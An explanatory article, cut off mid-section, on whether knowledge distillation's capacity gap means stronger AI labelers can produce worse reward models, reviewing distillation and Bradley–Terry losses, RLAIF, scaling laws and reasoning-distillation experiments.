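# Why stronger AI teachers sometimes produce worse reward models

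## Distillation, reward models and the argument that connects them

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger or more accurate one, the teacher. Engineers use it because small models are cheap and fast to run. A better teacher usually produces a better student, but several groups of researchers have found that, past a certain point, further improvements in the teacher make the student worse. They call this effect the capacity gap.

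A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots to give some kinds of answer more often than others. Reward models used to learn from human judgements, but many now learn from the judgements of a large language model. This is much like distillation, with the large model as teacher and the reward model as student. If the likeness is close enough, the capacity gap should appear here too, and a developer who pays for judgements from a stronger model could end up with a worse reward model.

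### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, put distillation into the form that most later work uses. One of their examples is a photograph of a BMW. Take a classifier with three classes: BMW, garbage truck and carrot. The hard label for the photograph is just "BMW", or (1, 0, 0) as a list of probabilities. A trained teacher gives something richer. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits $v_i$ into probabilities:

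$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's logits are 6 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −1 for carrot. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 98.1%, 1.8% and 0.09%. This distribution is a soft target. It ranks BMW first, as the hard label does, but it also makes garbage truck about twenty times as likely as carrot, which is information about how the teacher generalises. The student learns little of this at $T = 1$, because probabilities so close to zero barely affect the loss. At $T = 4$ the same logits give 65%, 24% and 11%, so the order stays the same but the unlikely classes affect the loss more.

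The student's loss combines both kinds of target. Write $q$ for the student's distribution and $y$ for the true class:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\left[-\log q_y^{(1)}\right] + \lambda\,T^2\left[-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\right]$$

The part with weight $1-\lambda$ is the ordinary loss for learning from hard labels. The part with weight $\lambda$ is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is lowest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The student learns only from the hard labels at $\lambda = 0$ and only from the teacher at $\lambda = 1$. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the true labels than on the soft targets. Gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so without the factor $T^2$, changing the temperature would also change the relative contribution of the two parts.

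On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. When they shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. Higher temperatures make the student match more of the teacher's detail about very unlikely classes, and they concluded that a student much too small to capture everything in the teacher may do better if it ignores some of that detail.

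In a language model, the classes are tokens (the words and word fragments in its vocabulary), and the loss applies at every position in a text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss with an extra term for numerical stability. Its main experiments set both $\lambda$ and $T$ to 1, so the teacher's distribution is the student's only target.

Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on post-training, distinguishes two meanings of "distillation". In the technical meaning, the student matches the teacher's full distribution. In the everyday meaning, a weaker model trains on whatever a stronger model outputs, and may see only one sampled answer per prompt.

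### The reward-model loss

Nobody can write down the correct score for a poem, but it is often possible to pick the better of two. Reward models therefore usually learn from preference pairs: a prompt, two answers, and a label for which answer is better. The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to scores. If the reward model gives the two answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the implied probability that the labeler picks the first is

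$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 differ by 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the reward model puts a 73% chance on the first answer. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeler's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked the first answer and 1.31 if the labeler picked the second, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used this loss for the reward model behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

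Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 imply a 73% chance that the higher-scored answer is preferred, as do any other two scores one point apart. A score of −14.5, an example from *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), can't be interpreted without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The labeler may also give a probability instead of a choice. Let $\pi$ be the labeler's probability for the first answer and $\Delta$ the score difference $r_1 - r_2$. The loss becomes

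$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\pi\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\pi)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$$

and reaches its minimum where $\sigma(\Delta) = \pi$. For a 60% label the best difference is about 0.41, so a reward model with scores of 2.0 and 1.0 is overconfident and training pulls the scores together. With a hard label there is no best difference, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. The soft version is the distillation loss from above with two classes, $\lambda = 1$ and $T = 1$, where the two scores serve as the student's logits.

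### Labels from a large model

Training reward models on AI labels goes back to Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless chatbot without any human labels for harm. They started with 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. A chatbot already fine-tuned on less harmful answers wrote two replies to each prompt. A separate language model, the labeler, then received the conversation, both replies, and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. The researchers presented the choice as a multiple-choice question and used the labeler's probabilities for options A and B as a soft label.

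They combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a reward model on both. The last step was reinforcement learning. The chatbot, now called the policy, wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring answers more likely.

Bai and colleagues describe the labels as "distilled back into a preference model", their name for the reward model. They found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. When they had the labeler reason in writing before it answered, its probabilities were nearly 0% or 100%, and restricting those probabilities to between 40% and 60% led to better behaviour.

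In that work the labeler was a pretrained model from Anthropic's own series. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used a labeler that was clearly larger than the models being trained. The labeler was Google's PaLM 2 Large, and the reward model and the policy both started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Because language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, they gave the labeler each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They remark that training on such labels "can be viewed as a form of model distillation". Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries as often as those from a policy whose reward model had learned from human labels.

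AI feedback spread in large part because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label less than one cent. He reports that AI feedback became the default after some early debate, although leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls distilling preferences from large models standard practice. Anthropic now uses its model Claude to produce synthetic data, including rankings of possible responses, for training later versions of Claude.

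### Labelling once or scoring throughout

A large model that can label pairs could also score the policy's answers directly, without a reward model. Developers often avoid this because of cost. The labeler runs once over a fixed dataset, so even a very large one need not be prohibitively expensive, as Lee and colleagues point out. A scorer has to run on every answer the policy writes. In the Constitutional AI experiments, the labeler judged 182,831 pairs, while the reinforcement learning used about 1.28 million prompts, each of which needs at least one score.

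Reward models that return a bare score are also much faster than judges that write out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues put the former at under 0.1 seconds per task and the latter at more than 10. Scoring 1.28 million answers one after another would take a day and a half at the faster speed and about five months at the slower. Real systems score answers in parallel, which shortens both times but leaves the ratio the same. The judges are slower because they generate thousands of tokens per judgement. Some of them had only 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the fast models had around 70 billion. Zhou and colleagues name delay and the provider's charges as the practical limits on direct scoring by frontier models. Large reward models can also be awkward to train. OpenAI's researchers used a reward model of only 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT,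 partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

Lee and colleagues tested direct scoring, in which the labeler rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler gives each one, $\sum_i i\,P(i)$, and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Direct scoring also avoids a problem they call staleness. A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before training, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from those. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeler for both methods, human annotators preferred the summaries from direct scoring to those from the distilled reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suspect that skipping distillation and avoiding staleness both contributed.

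Direct scoring has since become more common, often with a rubric (a checklist of criteria for each prompt). The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists it as one of three sources of reward, alongside learned reward models and rules that check an answer automatically, as in mathematics. The concern about capacity gaps applies most directly to learned reward models, because only they use a separate student model between the labeler and the policy.

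### What "stronger" and "worse" can mean

A labeler can be stronger because it is larger, because it does better on benchmarks, or because it agrees more often with a trusted reference such as human labels. These often go together, but not always. Zhou and colleagues tested models as judges on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgements. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 83.9, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.4. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters that averaged 70.9 over seven such benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o.

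Benchmark scores and human agreement can also rank labelers differently. Wang and colleagues built a reasoning judge that beat their bare-score model by 81.4 to 76.3 on JudgeBench, where the pairs differ mostly in correctness. It lost by 83.8 to 91.6 on human judgements of qualities such as clarity and repetition, so which model is the stronger labeler depends on what they are judging.

"Worse" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that a reward model matches its labeler less closely (lower fidelity), that it is less accurate on unseen pairs when measured against a trusted reference, or that it trains a worse policy.

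Fidelity, how often a reward model agrees with its labeler, is different from accuracy, how often it is right. Suppose a labeler is right on 90% of pairs and a reward model agrees with it on 80%. The reward model could be right on 70% to 90% of pairs, depending on how many of their disagreements are cases where the labeler is wrong. Busbridge and colleagues measured both quantities in language models. Every improvement in the teacher increased the mismatch between student and teacher, even when it also made the student better at predicting real text, so a drop in fidelity doesn't prove that the student is worse.

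Higher accuracy on fixed pairs does not guarantee a better policy either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for short stories, some that reason before giving a verdict and some that give only the verdict, and used them directly to train policies. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policies' ratings peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the worse results, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method and the ratings came from a third model.

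### The argument

The case for expecting a capacity gap in reward models has three premises:

1. A student can get worse as its teacher gets stronger.
2. Training a reward model on AI labels is distillation of the relevant kind.
3. Frontier labelers are far stronger than the reward models they label for.

Therefore a stronger labeler may give a worse reward model.

Premise 1 is a claim about distillation in general, supported by experiments on image classifiers and language models. Premise 2 is based on the shared form of the two losses and on how Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues describe their own methods. Many examples support premise 3. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) includes a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on GPT-4's labels, and Zhou and colleagues trained one of the same size on GPT-4o's labels.

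One can test the conclusion by keeping the prompts, the answers and the small reward model fixed while using a series of increasingly strong labelers. If the argument is sound, then at some point in the series the labels should keep getting more accurate while the reward model trained on them gets less accurate.

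## Evidence that a stronger teacher can give a worse student

One way to test premise 1 is to train copies of the same student, each on a stronger teacher than the last, and see whether the copies stop improving. Cho and Hariharan did this with image classifiers in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), and later groups repeated it with language models.

### Image classifiers

Cho and Hariharan started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One student, with 16 layers and 170,000 parameters, misclassified 8.75% of the test images when trained on the true labels alone. The teachers in the table below also had 16 layers, but their layers were up to eight times as wide. Each student error is the average of five runs.

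| Teacher's width | Teacher's parameters (millions) | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 8.75% | 8.18% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 6.27% | 7.61% |
| 3 | 1.55 | 5.34% | 7.68% |
| 4 | 2.74 | 4.96% | 7.73% |
| 6 | 6.17 | 4.53% | 7.93% |
| 8 | 10.96 | 4.41% | 8.03% |

The teacher improves in every row, but the student improves only up to a teacher width of 2 and then slowly gets worse, though even the widest teacher gives a better student than no teacher. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.07 and 0.26 points, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance, but the full rise in the student's error from 7.61% to 8.03% is too big to be explained by variation between runs.

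Other series showed a less consistent trend. As the teacher grew from 40 to 250 layers, the same student's error rose from 8.32% to 8.79%, but the rise was not steady. The error was 8.81% with an 88-layer teacher and 8.48% with a 100-layer one. Distillation barely changed the error of a 28-layer student, which was 7.10% without a teacher and between 6.95% and 7.23% with teachers of different widths.

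On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, an 18-layer student had an error of 30.24% without a teacher. With teachers of 18, 34 and 50 layers, its error rose to 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%, so the better teachers did more harm. Cho and Hariharan found that the teacher's targets helped early in training and hurt later, so they dropped the targets partway and finished on the true labels alone. The errors then fell to 29.01%, 29.16% and 29.35%, and a 152-layer teacher gave 29.45%. All four results were better than training without a teacher, but the smallest teacher still gave the lowest error.

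Cho and Hariharan raised the temperature to 20 on ImageNet, and the order of the teachers stayed the same. This counts against one possible explanation, that a very accurate teacher is nearly certain of every answer, so its soft targets are little better than hard labels. If that were the cause, a higher temperature should have fixed the problem.

That left two explanations. Either the student copies a strong teacher well but copying doesn't make it more accurate, or it can't copy a strong teacher well. To find out which was right, they counted how often the student and teacher chose different classes. The 16-layer student disagreed with the width-3 teacher on 6.3% of test images and with the width-8 teacher on 7.0%. They concluded that the student has too little capacity to copy a strong teacher.

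The paper's figures for the training images make that conclusion less secure. On those images, the student disagreed with the two teachers almost equally often, 1.70% and 1.69% of the time. If the student were too small to represent what the larger teacher does, it should have had more trouble matching that teacher on these images too. Agreement on the top class is a coarse measure, since both networks get most training images right, but the counts directly show only a failure to match the teacher on *new* images.

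Their remedy was to stop training the teacher early. They trained the width-8 teacher for 65 passes through the data instead of 200, which raised its error from 4.41% to 5.27%. The student's error fell from 8.03% to 7.48%, lower than with any fully trained teacher in the table. On ImageNet, stopping the 50-layer teacher early raised its error from 23.85% to 27.01% and lowered the student's from 29.35% to 29.05%. Stopping early didn't change the teachers' number of parameters, so size alone can't have been the problem.

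### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues studied the question in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model by its average hard-label loss on the next tokens of held-out text, where lower is better.

A student's loss could depend on the sizes of the teacher and student and on how much text each trained on. Testing every combination would take far too much compute, so the study used three sets of experiments.

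- To see how the student matters, they took six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb for spending a training budget well). For each teacher they fixed four computing budgets and varied the student within each budget, from small students with much text to large students with little.
- To see how the teacher matters, they fixed four students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters and varied the teachers in the same way. This separates a teacher's size from the length of its training.
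- To cover as wide a range as possible, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and gave each size of student at least four different amounts of text.

In the third set, the students' losses fell and then rose again as the teachers improved, a U-shaped pattern called the capacity gap. The second set showed that the teacher's loss drives this pattern. When Busbridge and colleagues plotted the students' losses against the teachers' losses, the points for teachers of all sizes fell on one smooth curve. A small teacher with long training and a large teacher with short training produced equally good students if the two teachers had the same loss.

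The older image experiments are roughly consistent with this. Three of Cho and Hariharan's teachers had errors close to 5.3%: one of width 3 with full training, one of width 6 trained for 80 passes, and one of width 8 trained for 65 passes. Their students had similar errors of 7.68%, 7.69% and 7.48%, even though the widest teacher has seven times as many parameters as the narrowest.

Busbridge and colleagues turned the results into a formula. It starts from the loss that the student would reach by ordinary training, without a teacher:

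$$\tilde{L}_S = E + \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $N_S$ is the student's size and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other term shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more text. With a teacher whose loss is $L_T$, the student's loss becomes

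$$L_S = L_T + \frac{H\,M}{L_T^{c_0}}$$

where, with $r$ as the ratio $L_T/(d_1\tilde{L}_S)$,

$$H = \left(\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}} + \frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}\right)^{\gamma'}, \qquad M = \left(1 + r^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula is easier to read as $L_S = L_T + \text{gap}$, where the gap is how far the student falls short of its teacher. The gap has three factors:

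- The factor $H$ depends only on the student. It goes to zero as the student's size and data grow without limit, so an unlimited student would match any teacher exactly.
- The factor $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher's loss falls. Better teachers are harder to match.
- The factor $M$ compares the teacher with the student. If $L_T$ is well above $d_1\tilde{L}_S$, the teacher is weak by the student's standards, this factor is close to zero, and the student copies the teacher almost perfectly. If $L_T$ is well below, the factor is close to 1 and the student feels the full gap. The constant $f_1$ sets how sudden the change is.

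So a better teacher always lowers $L_T$ and widens the gap, and the student's loss falls only if $L_T$ falls by more than the gap grows. In an invented example, a teacher with a loss of 2.6 and a gap of 0.05 gives a student with a loss of 2.65. If the teacher improves to 2.4 and the gap grows to 0.15, the student's loss falls to 2.55. If the teacher improves again to 2.2 and the gap grows to 0.40, the student's loss rises to 2.60, so the second teacher produces the best student even though the third teacher has the lowest loss.

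The formula also explains why the best teacher for a larger student is a stronger one. The factor $H$ is smaller for a larger student, so the gap is narrower with any teacher. A larger student also has a lower $\tilde{L}_S$, so a teacher has to be stronger before the gap opens. Busbridge and colleagues find that the loss of the best teacher falls as a power of the student's size, and falls faster once the student can match that teacher.

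An earlier rule used the teacher's size instead of its loss. Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues describe this as a special case of their own law. If every teacher is trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, a teacher's size determines its loss, so a rule about one can be restated as a rule about the other. The size rule fails when teachers have had unusually long or short training, which matters in practice because developers now often train small models on far more text than the 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters calls for.

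The fitted law is accurate to about 1%, including on models stronger than those used to fit it. Busbridge and colleagues also prove that a U-shape must occur in a simplified mathematical model of distillation. But the law always gives a positive gap, so it can't predict a student that beats its teacher, which happened in some of the experiments. All the models trained on a single collection of web text, and the students learned from the teacher's full distributions. The researchers expect similar behaviour when a student learns from text sampled from the teacher, but they did not test it.

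### Familiar and unfamiliar text

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) shows that the teacher's loss is all that matters for one kind of test, but not for others. It reports an experiment with 24 teachers in four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on six amounts of text, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each taught the same student, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that trained on 50 billion tokens. Lu and Liu mixed the teacher's targets with the true next tokens and tried six values of the weight $\lambda$ for each teacher.

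They tested the students on unseen text from the same source as the training data, on 11 other collections (including code, legal cases and news), and on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. For text, they report perplexity, which is $e$ to the power of the loss, so teachers with equal perplexity have equal loss. Three of their teachers have a perplexity of about 10. The table shows how much the student improved over the same student without a teacher.

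| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | Gain on familiar text | Gain on other text | Gain on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 10.3 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 8.0 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

On familiar text the three gains are nearly the same, which matches the scaling law. On other text, the small teacher with long training gives a clearly larger gain. Lu and Liu suggest that this teacher benefits from having seen more text. Reward models have to score answers that drift from their training data, so the results on unfamiliar text are probably more relevant to them.

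The reversal also showed up mainly on unfamiliar material. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the student's gain on benchmarks was 4.3% with a teacher of its own size, 3.5% with the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher for longer also eventually reduced its student's gains. The gain on unfamiliar text peaked at 8.9% when the teacher had seen 100 billion tokens and fell to 7.2% at 300 billion, while the gain on familiar text fell only from 4.2% to 4.0%. When the student learned from the teacher's targets alone, as in the scaling-law experiments, there was no reversal on familiar text.

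This result doesn't necessarily contradict Busbridge and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter teacher has less than five times as many parameters as this student, and that gap may be too small to reach the point where a stronger teacher starts to make the student worse.

The benchmark differences are also small. The student got about 40% of the questions right without a teacher, so the difference between a relative gain of 4.3% and one of 2.8% is about 0.6 percentage points. The gain also didn't fall steadily. As the 8-billion teacher's training increased from 30 to 300 billion tokens, its student's gains were 4.3%, 3.2%, 3.9%, 3.2% and 2.8%. As expected, a larger teacher seems to work better with a larger student. With all models trained on 50 billion tokens, replacing the 3.8-billion teacher with the 8-billion one cut a 0.7-billion student's gain from 2.7% to 1.9%, while a 3.8-billion student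 did slightly better with the larger teacher.

### Reasoning traces

Developers often distil reasoning by having a large model write out solutions and training a small model on the text. The student isn't trained on the teacher's probabilities, so the scaling law may not apply.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. They scored each student by its average over five mathematics benchmarks. In one comparison the teachers were two models from the same family, with 3 and 72 billion parameters. In the other, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones, with second thoughts and changes of approach. These are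 the results for the Qwen students:

| Student's parameters | Small teacher | Large teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

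Li and colleagues found that the smallest students did better with the small teacher and with short solutions, while the larger students did better with the large teacher and with long solutions. They call this the small model learnability gap. The Llama students followed the same pattern, except that only the 1-billion-parameter model did better with the small teacher.

The evidence about teacher size is weaker than it looks in the table. Only three of the ten students did worse with the large teacher, by 3.5, 0.8 and 1.9 points. Two of the five benchmarks have only 40 and 30 problems, and all five count equally in the average. One extra correct answer on the 30-problem test raises the average by 0.67 points, so a difference of 0.8 could come from one or two problems. The differences for long solutions are larger, up to 7.1 points, but long solutions are also a different kind of text, not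 just the work of a stronger teacher. One of the small students trained on them kept repeating itself and failed to stop.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, April 2026) repeated the Qwen experiments with the original data and code, and also tested the student before distillation, which the original comparison had left out. In most cases the undistilled student was better than either distilled version, so a developer would have done better to skip distillation. These students had already learned a good deal of mathematics, and training on another model's solutions apparently overwrote some of it. The table above therefore mostly ranks teachers by how much they harmed the student.

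Kajitsuka and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues kept only the training problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved. This is a fair way to isolate the quality of the solutions, but it removes a real advantage of the stronger teacher, which solves more problems and so supplies more examples, including harder ones.

For their own experiments, Kajitsuka and colleagues wanted tasks where distillation could help, so they chose 15 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and each teacher supplied every example it had solved. The students averaged about 43% before distillation, 67.5% after distillation from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, and 68.0% after distillation from a 72-billion-parameter one. When the researchers went back to using only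 problems that both teachers had solved, the smaller teacher produced the better students, which averaged 65.7% compared with 64.3% for the larger teacher's students.

So the larger teacher's solutions were, if anything, slightly worse to learn from, but it made up for this by supplying more. The clearest case was a task about closing brackets in the right order. The larger teacher solved about twice as many of these problems as the smaller one, and its students were ahead by an average of 18.5 points. When both groups of students had equal amounts of data, the smaller teacher's students were ahead by 0.25 points.

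A labeler of preference pairs doesn't have this advantage. It labels every pair, correctly or not, so using a stronger labeler makes the labels more accurate but doesn't increase their number.

The results for single tasks are mixed. Kajitsuka and colleagues counted a capacity gap wherever the weaker teacher did better with the smallest students and lost that advantage as the students grew. They found this pattern in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation by the 14- and 72-billion-parameter teachers reliably helped, but in only two of ten tasks when they compared short and long solutions, and in one of five with teachers from Google's Gemma family. Each result comes from a single run with about 100 test questions, so a score of 70% has a standard error of more than 4 points. Eight out of eleven is a reason to take the effect seriously, but the result for any particular task is weak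 evidence.

### Patient teachers

Beyer and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent*, present the main case against a fixed capacity gap. They found that student image classifiers can benefit from large teachers if training makes a very large number of passes through the data, and if teacher and student see the same version of each image whenever the software crops or distorts it. On this view, many reported failures come from stopping training too soon.

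A lack of consistency can't explain the results of Busbridge and colleagues, since their teachers and students always read the same text. A lack of patience is harder to rule out, because training on more tokens did make the student better. But even with the best possible teacher, very long distillation only matched the loss of ordinary training on the same text, and with any other teacher the student ended up worse. In the formula, the term $B'/D_S^{\beta'}$ disappears as $D_S$ grows but $A'/N_S^{\alpha'}$ stays, so more data narrows the gap between student and teacher without closing it.

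Busbridge and colleagues say they don't know what causes the disagreement, but they list ways the experiments differ. Beyer and colleagues trained repeatedly on a limited set of images, while Busbridge and colleagues used mostly fresh text. An image classifier chooses among relatively few classes, usually with one clearly right, whereas a language model chooses among many tokens, several of which are often reasonable. The network designs were different too.

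Repetition may explain part of the difference between these results. A student that sees the same labelled images repeatedly soon has nothing more to learn from the labels, but it can still learn from a teacher's full distributions. A student reading fresh text gets new information from every token even without a teacher. Repetition can't explain all of the difference, because Cho and Hariharan's students went through CIFAR-10 200 times and the capacity gap was still there.

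Reward models are closer to the image classifiers in two of these respects. They learn from a limited set of pairs, and each pair has only two possible labels. The scaling law may therefore underestimate how much they can gain from a strong labeler.

### How large the effect is

The next table compares the main results. For each experiment, it gives the student's result with the best of the weaker teachers, with the strongest teacher and with no teacher.

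| Experiment | Best weaker teacher | Strongest teacher | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Hariharan, CIFAR-10, error | 7.61% | 8.03% | 8.75% |
| Cho and Hariharan, ImageNet with targets dropped partway, error | 29.01% | 29.45% | 30.24% |
| Lu and Liu, benchmark gain | 4.3% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, 0.5-billion student, mathematics score | 20.4 | 16.9 | not reported |
| Kajitsuka and colleagues, all solved examples, reasoning score | 67.5 | 68.0 | about 43 |

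Premise 1, that a student can get worse as its teacher gets stronger, is true as stated. Researchers have seen this in image classifiers, in language models that learn from full distributions and, with weaker evidence, in language models that learn from written solutions. In the first three rows, students of the strongest teacher missed out on a little over a third of what they could have gained from distillation, but still did better than with no teacher. In the unmodified ImageNet runs and most of the mathematics runs, students did worse with distillation than with no teacher, but the weaker teachers also did harm in those runs.

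The effect is most common where the student is very small for its task. It was weak or absent for Qwen students with 7 billion parameters or more, for a 1.7-billion-parameter student tested on familiar text, and on tasks where the stronger teacher could solve many more problems than the weaker one. The point at which a teacher became too strong depended on the student's size, the amount of training data and the choice of test, so a developer can't tell from a teacher's strength alone whether it is too strong.

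## Why a student fails to learn from a stronger teacher

Knowing what causes the capacity gap could help developers judge whether a reward model would suffer from it. Researchers have offered five main explanations. They can all be true at once, but each leaves some of the evidence unexplained.

### Targets out of the student's reach

A strong teacher's answers may depend on patterns that a small student cannot compute. Busbridge and colleagues studied this idea in a mathematical model simple enough to solve by hand.

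In the model, the function to learn is a weighted sum, $f^\star = \sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i$, where the $\phi_i$ are fixed components, none of which can replace another, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on each. The teacher can use the first $m$ components and the student the first $n$. The norm of the function each one learns, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, can be at most $T$ for the teacher and $D$ for the student, with $D \le T$. Data is unlimited and training always finds the best solution within these limits, so sampling noise and poor training can't affect the result.

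The best teacher uses the true coefficients multiplied by a factor $C$:

$$C = \min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\le m}\alpha_i^2}}\right)$$

If the true coefficients fit within the limit, the teacher uses them unchanged. If they don't, it shrinks them all in the same proportion. The student copies the teacher's coefficients for the blocks they share and shrinks them again, by a factor $Q$, only if they exceed its own limit. With $k = \min(m,n)$, the errors are

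$$e_T = \sqrt{(1-C)^2\sum_{i\le m}\alpha_i^2 + \sum_{i>m}\alpha_i^2}, \qquad e_S = \sqrt{(1-CQ)^2\sum_{i\le k}\alpha_i^2 + \sum_{i>k}\alpha_i^2}$$

Suppose a target has four components, each with a coefficient of 1. The student can use two of them, and both norm limits are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414.

| Teacher's components | Each teacher coefficient | Teacher's error | Each student coefficient | Student's error |
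|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.732 | 1 | 1.732 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 0.8165 | 1.049 | 0.8165 | 1.438 |
| 4 | 0.7071 | 0.586 | 0.7071 | 1.474 |

In the third row, three coefficients of 1 would have a norm of 1.732, which is over the limit, so $C = 1.414/1.732 = 0.8165$. The teacher is now off by 0.1835 on three components and by 1 on the fourth, and its error is $\sqrt{3 \times 0.1835^2 + 1} = 1.049$. The student copies 0.8165 for its two components and misses the other two entirely, so its error is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1835^2 + 2} = 1.438$. It could have used coefficients of 1 without breaking its own limit, and would have done so if it had learned from the target directly. ($Q$ is 1 in every row. The paper's written proof attributes the student's decline to $Q$, but by its own formulas the factor that shrinks is $C$.)

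Without a norm limit, the teacher's coefficients are all 1, however many components it uses, and the student's error stays at 1.414 for teachers with two, three or four components. The extra components don't harm the student because it leaves out what it can't use. The harm in the table comes from a teacher that gives up accuracy on what the student can learn in order to cover what it can't. Raising the teacher's limit from 1.414 to 2 is enough to prevent this, since a four-component teacher can then match the target perfectly. The model therefore predicts a capacity gap only among teachers that gain new abilities by getting worse at old ones, and it isn't obvious that large neural networks do this.

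Busbridge and colleagues also produced a U-shape by training small neural networks on an invented puzzle. Each input is a row of eight digits from 0 to 2 and a pointer to one of them. If it points to a 0, the answer is that 0's position. Otherwise, the answer is the position of the other place where the same digit occurs. In the row 1 1 2 0 1 2 0 0, with the pointer at the second 2, the answer is the position of the first 2.

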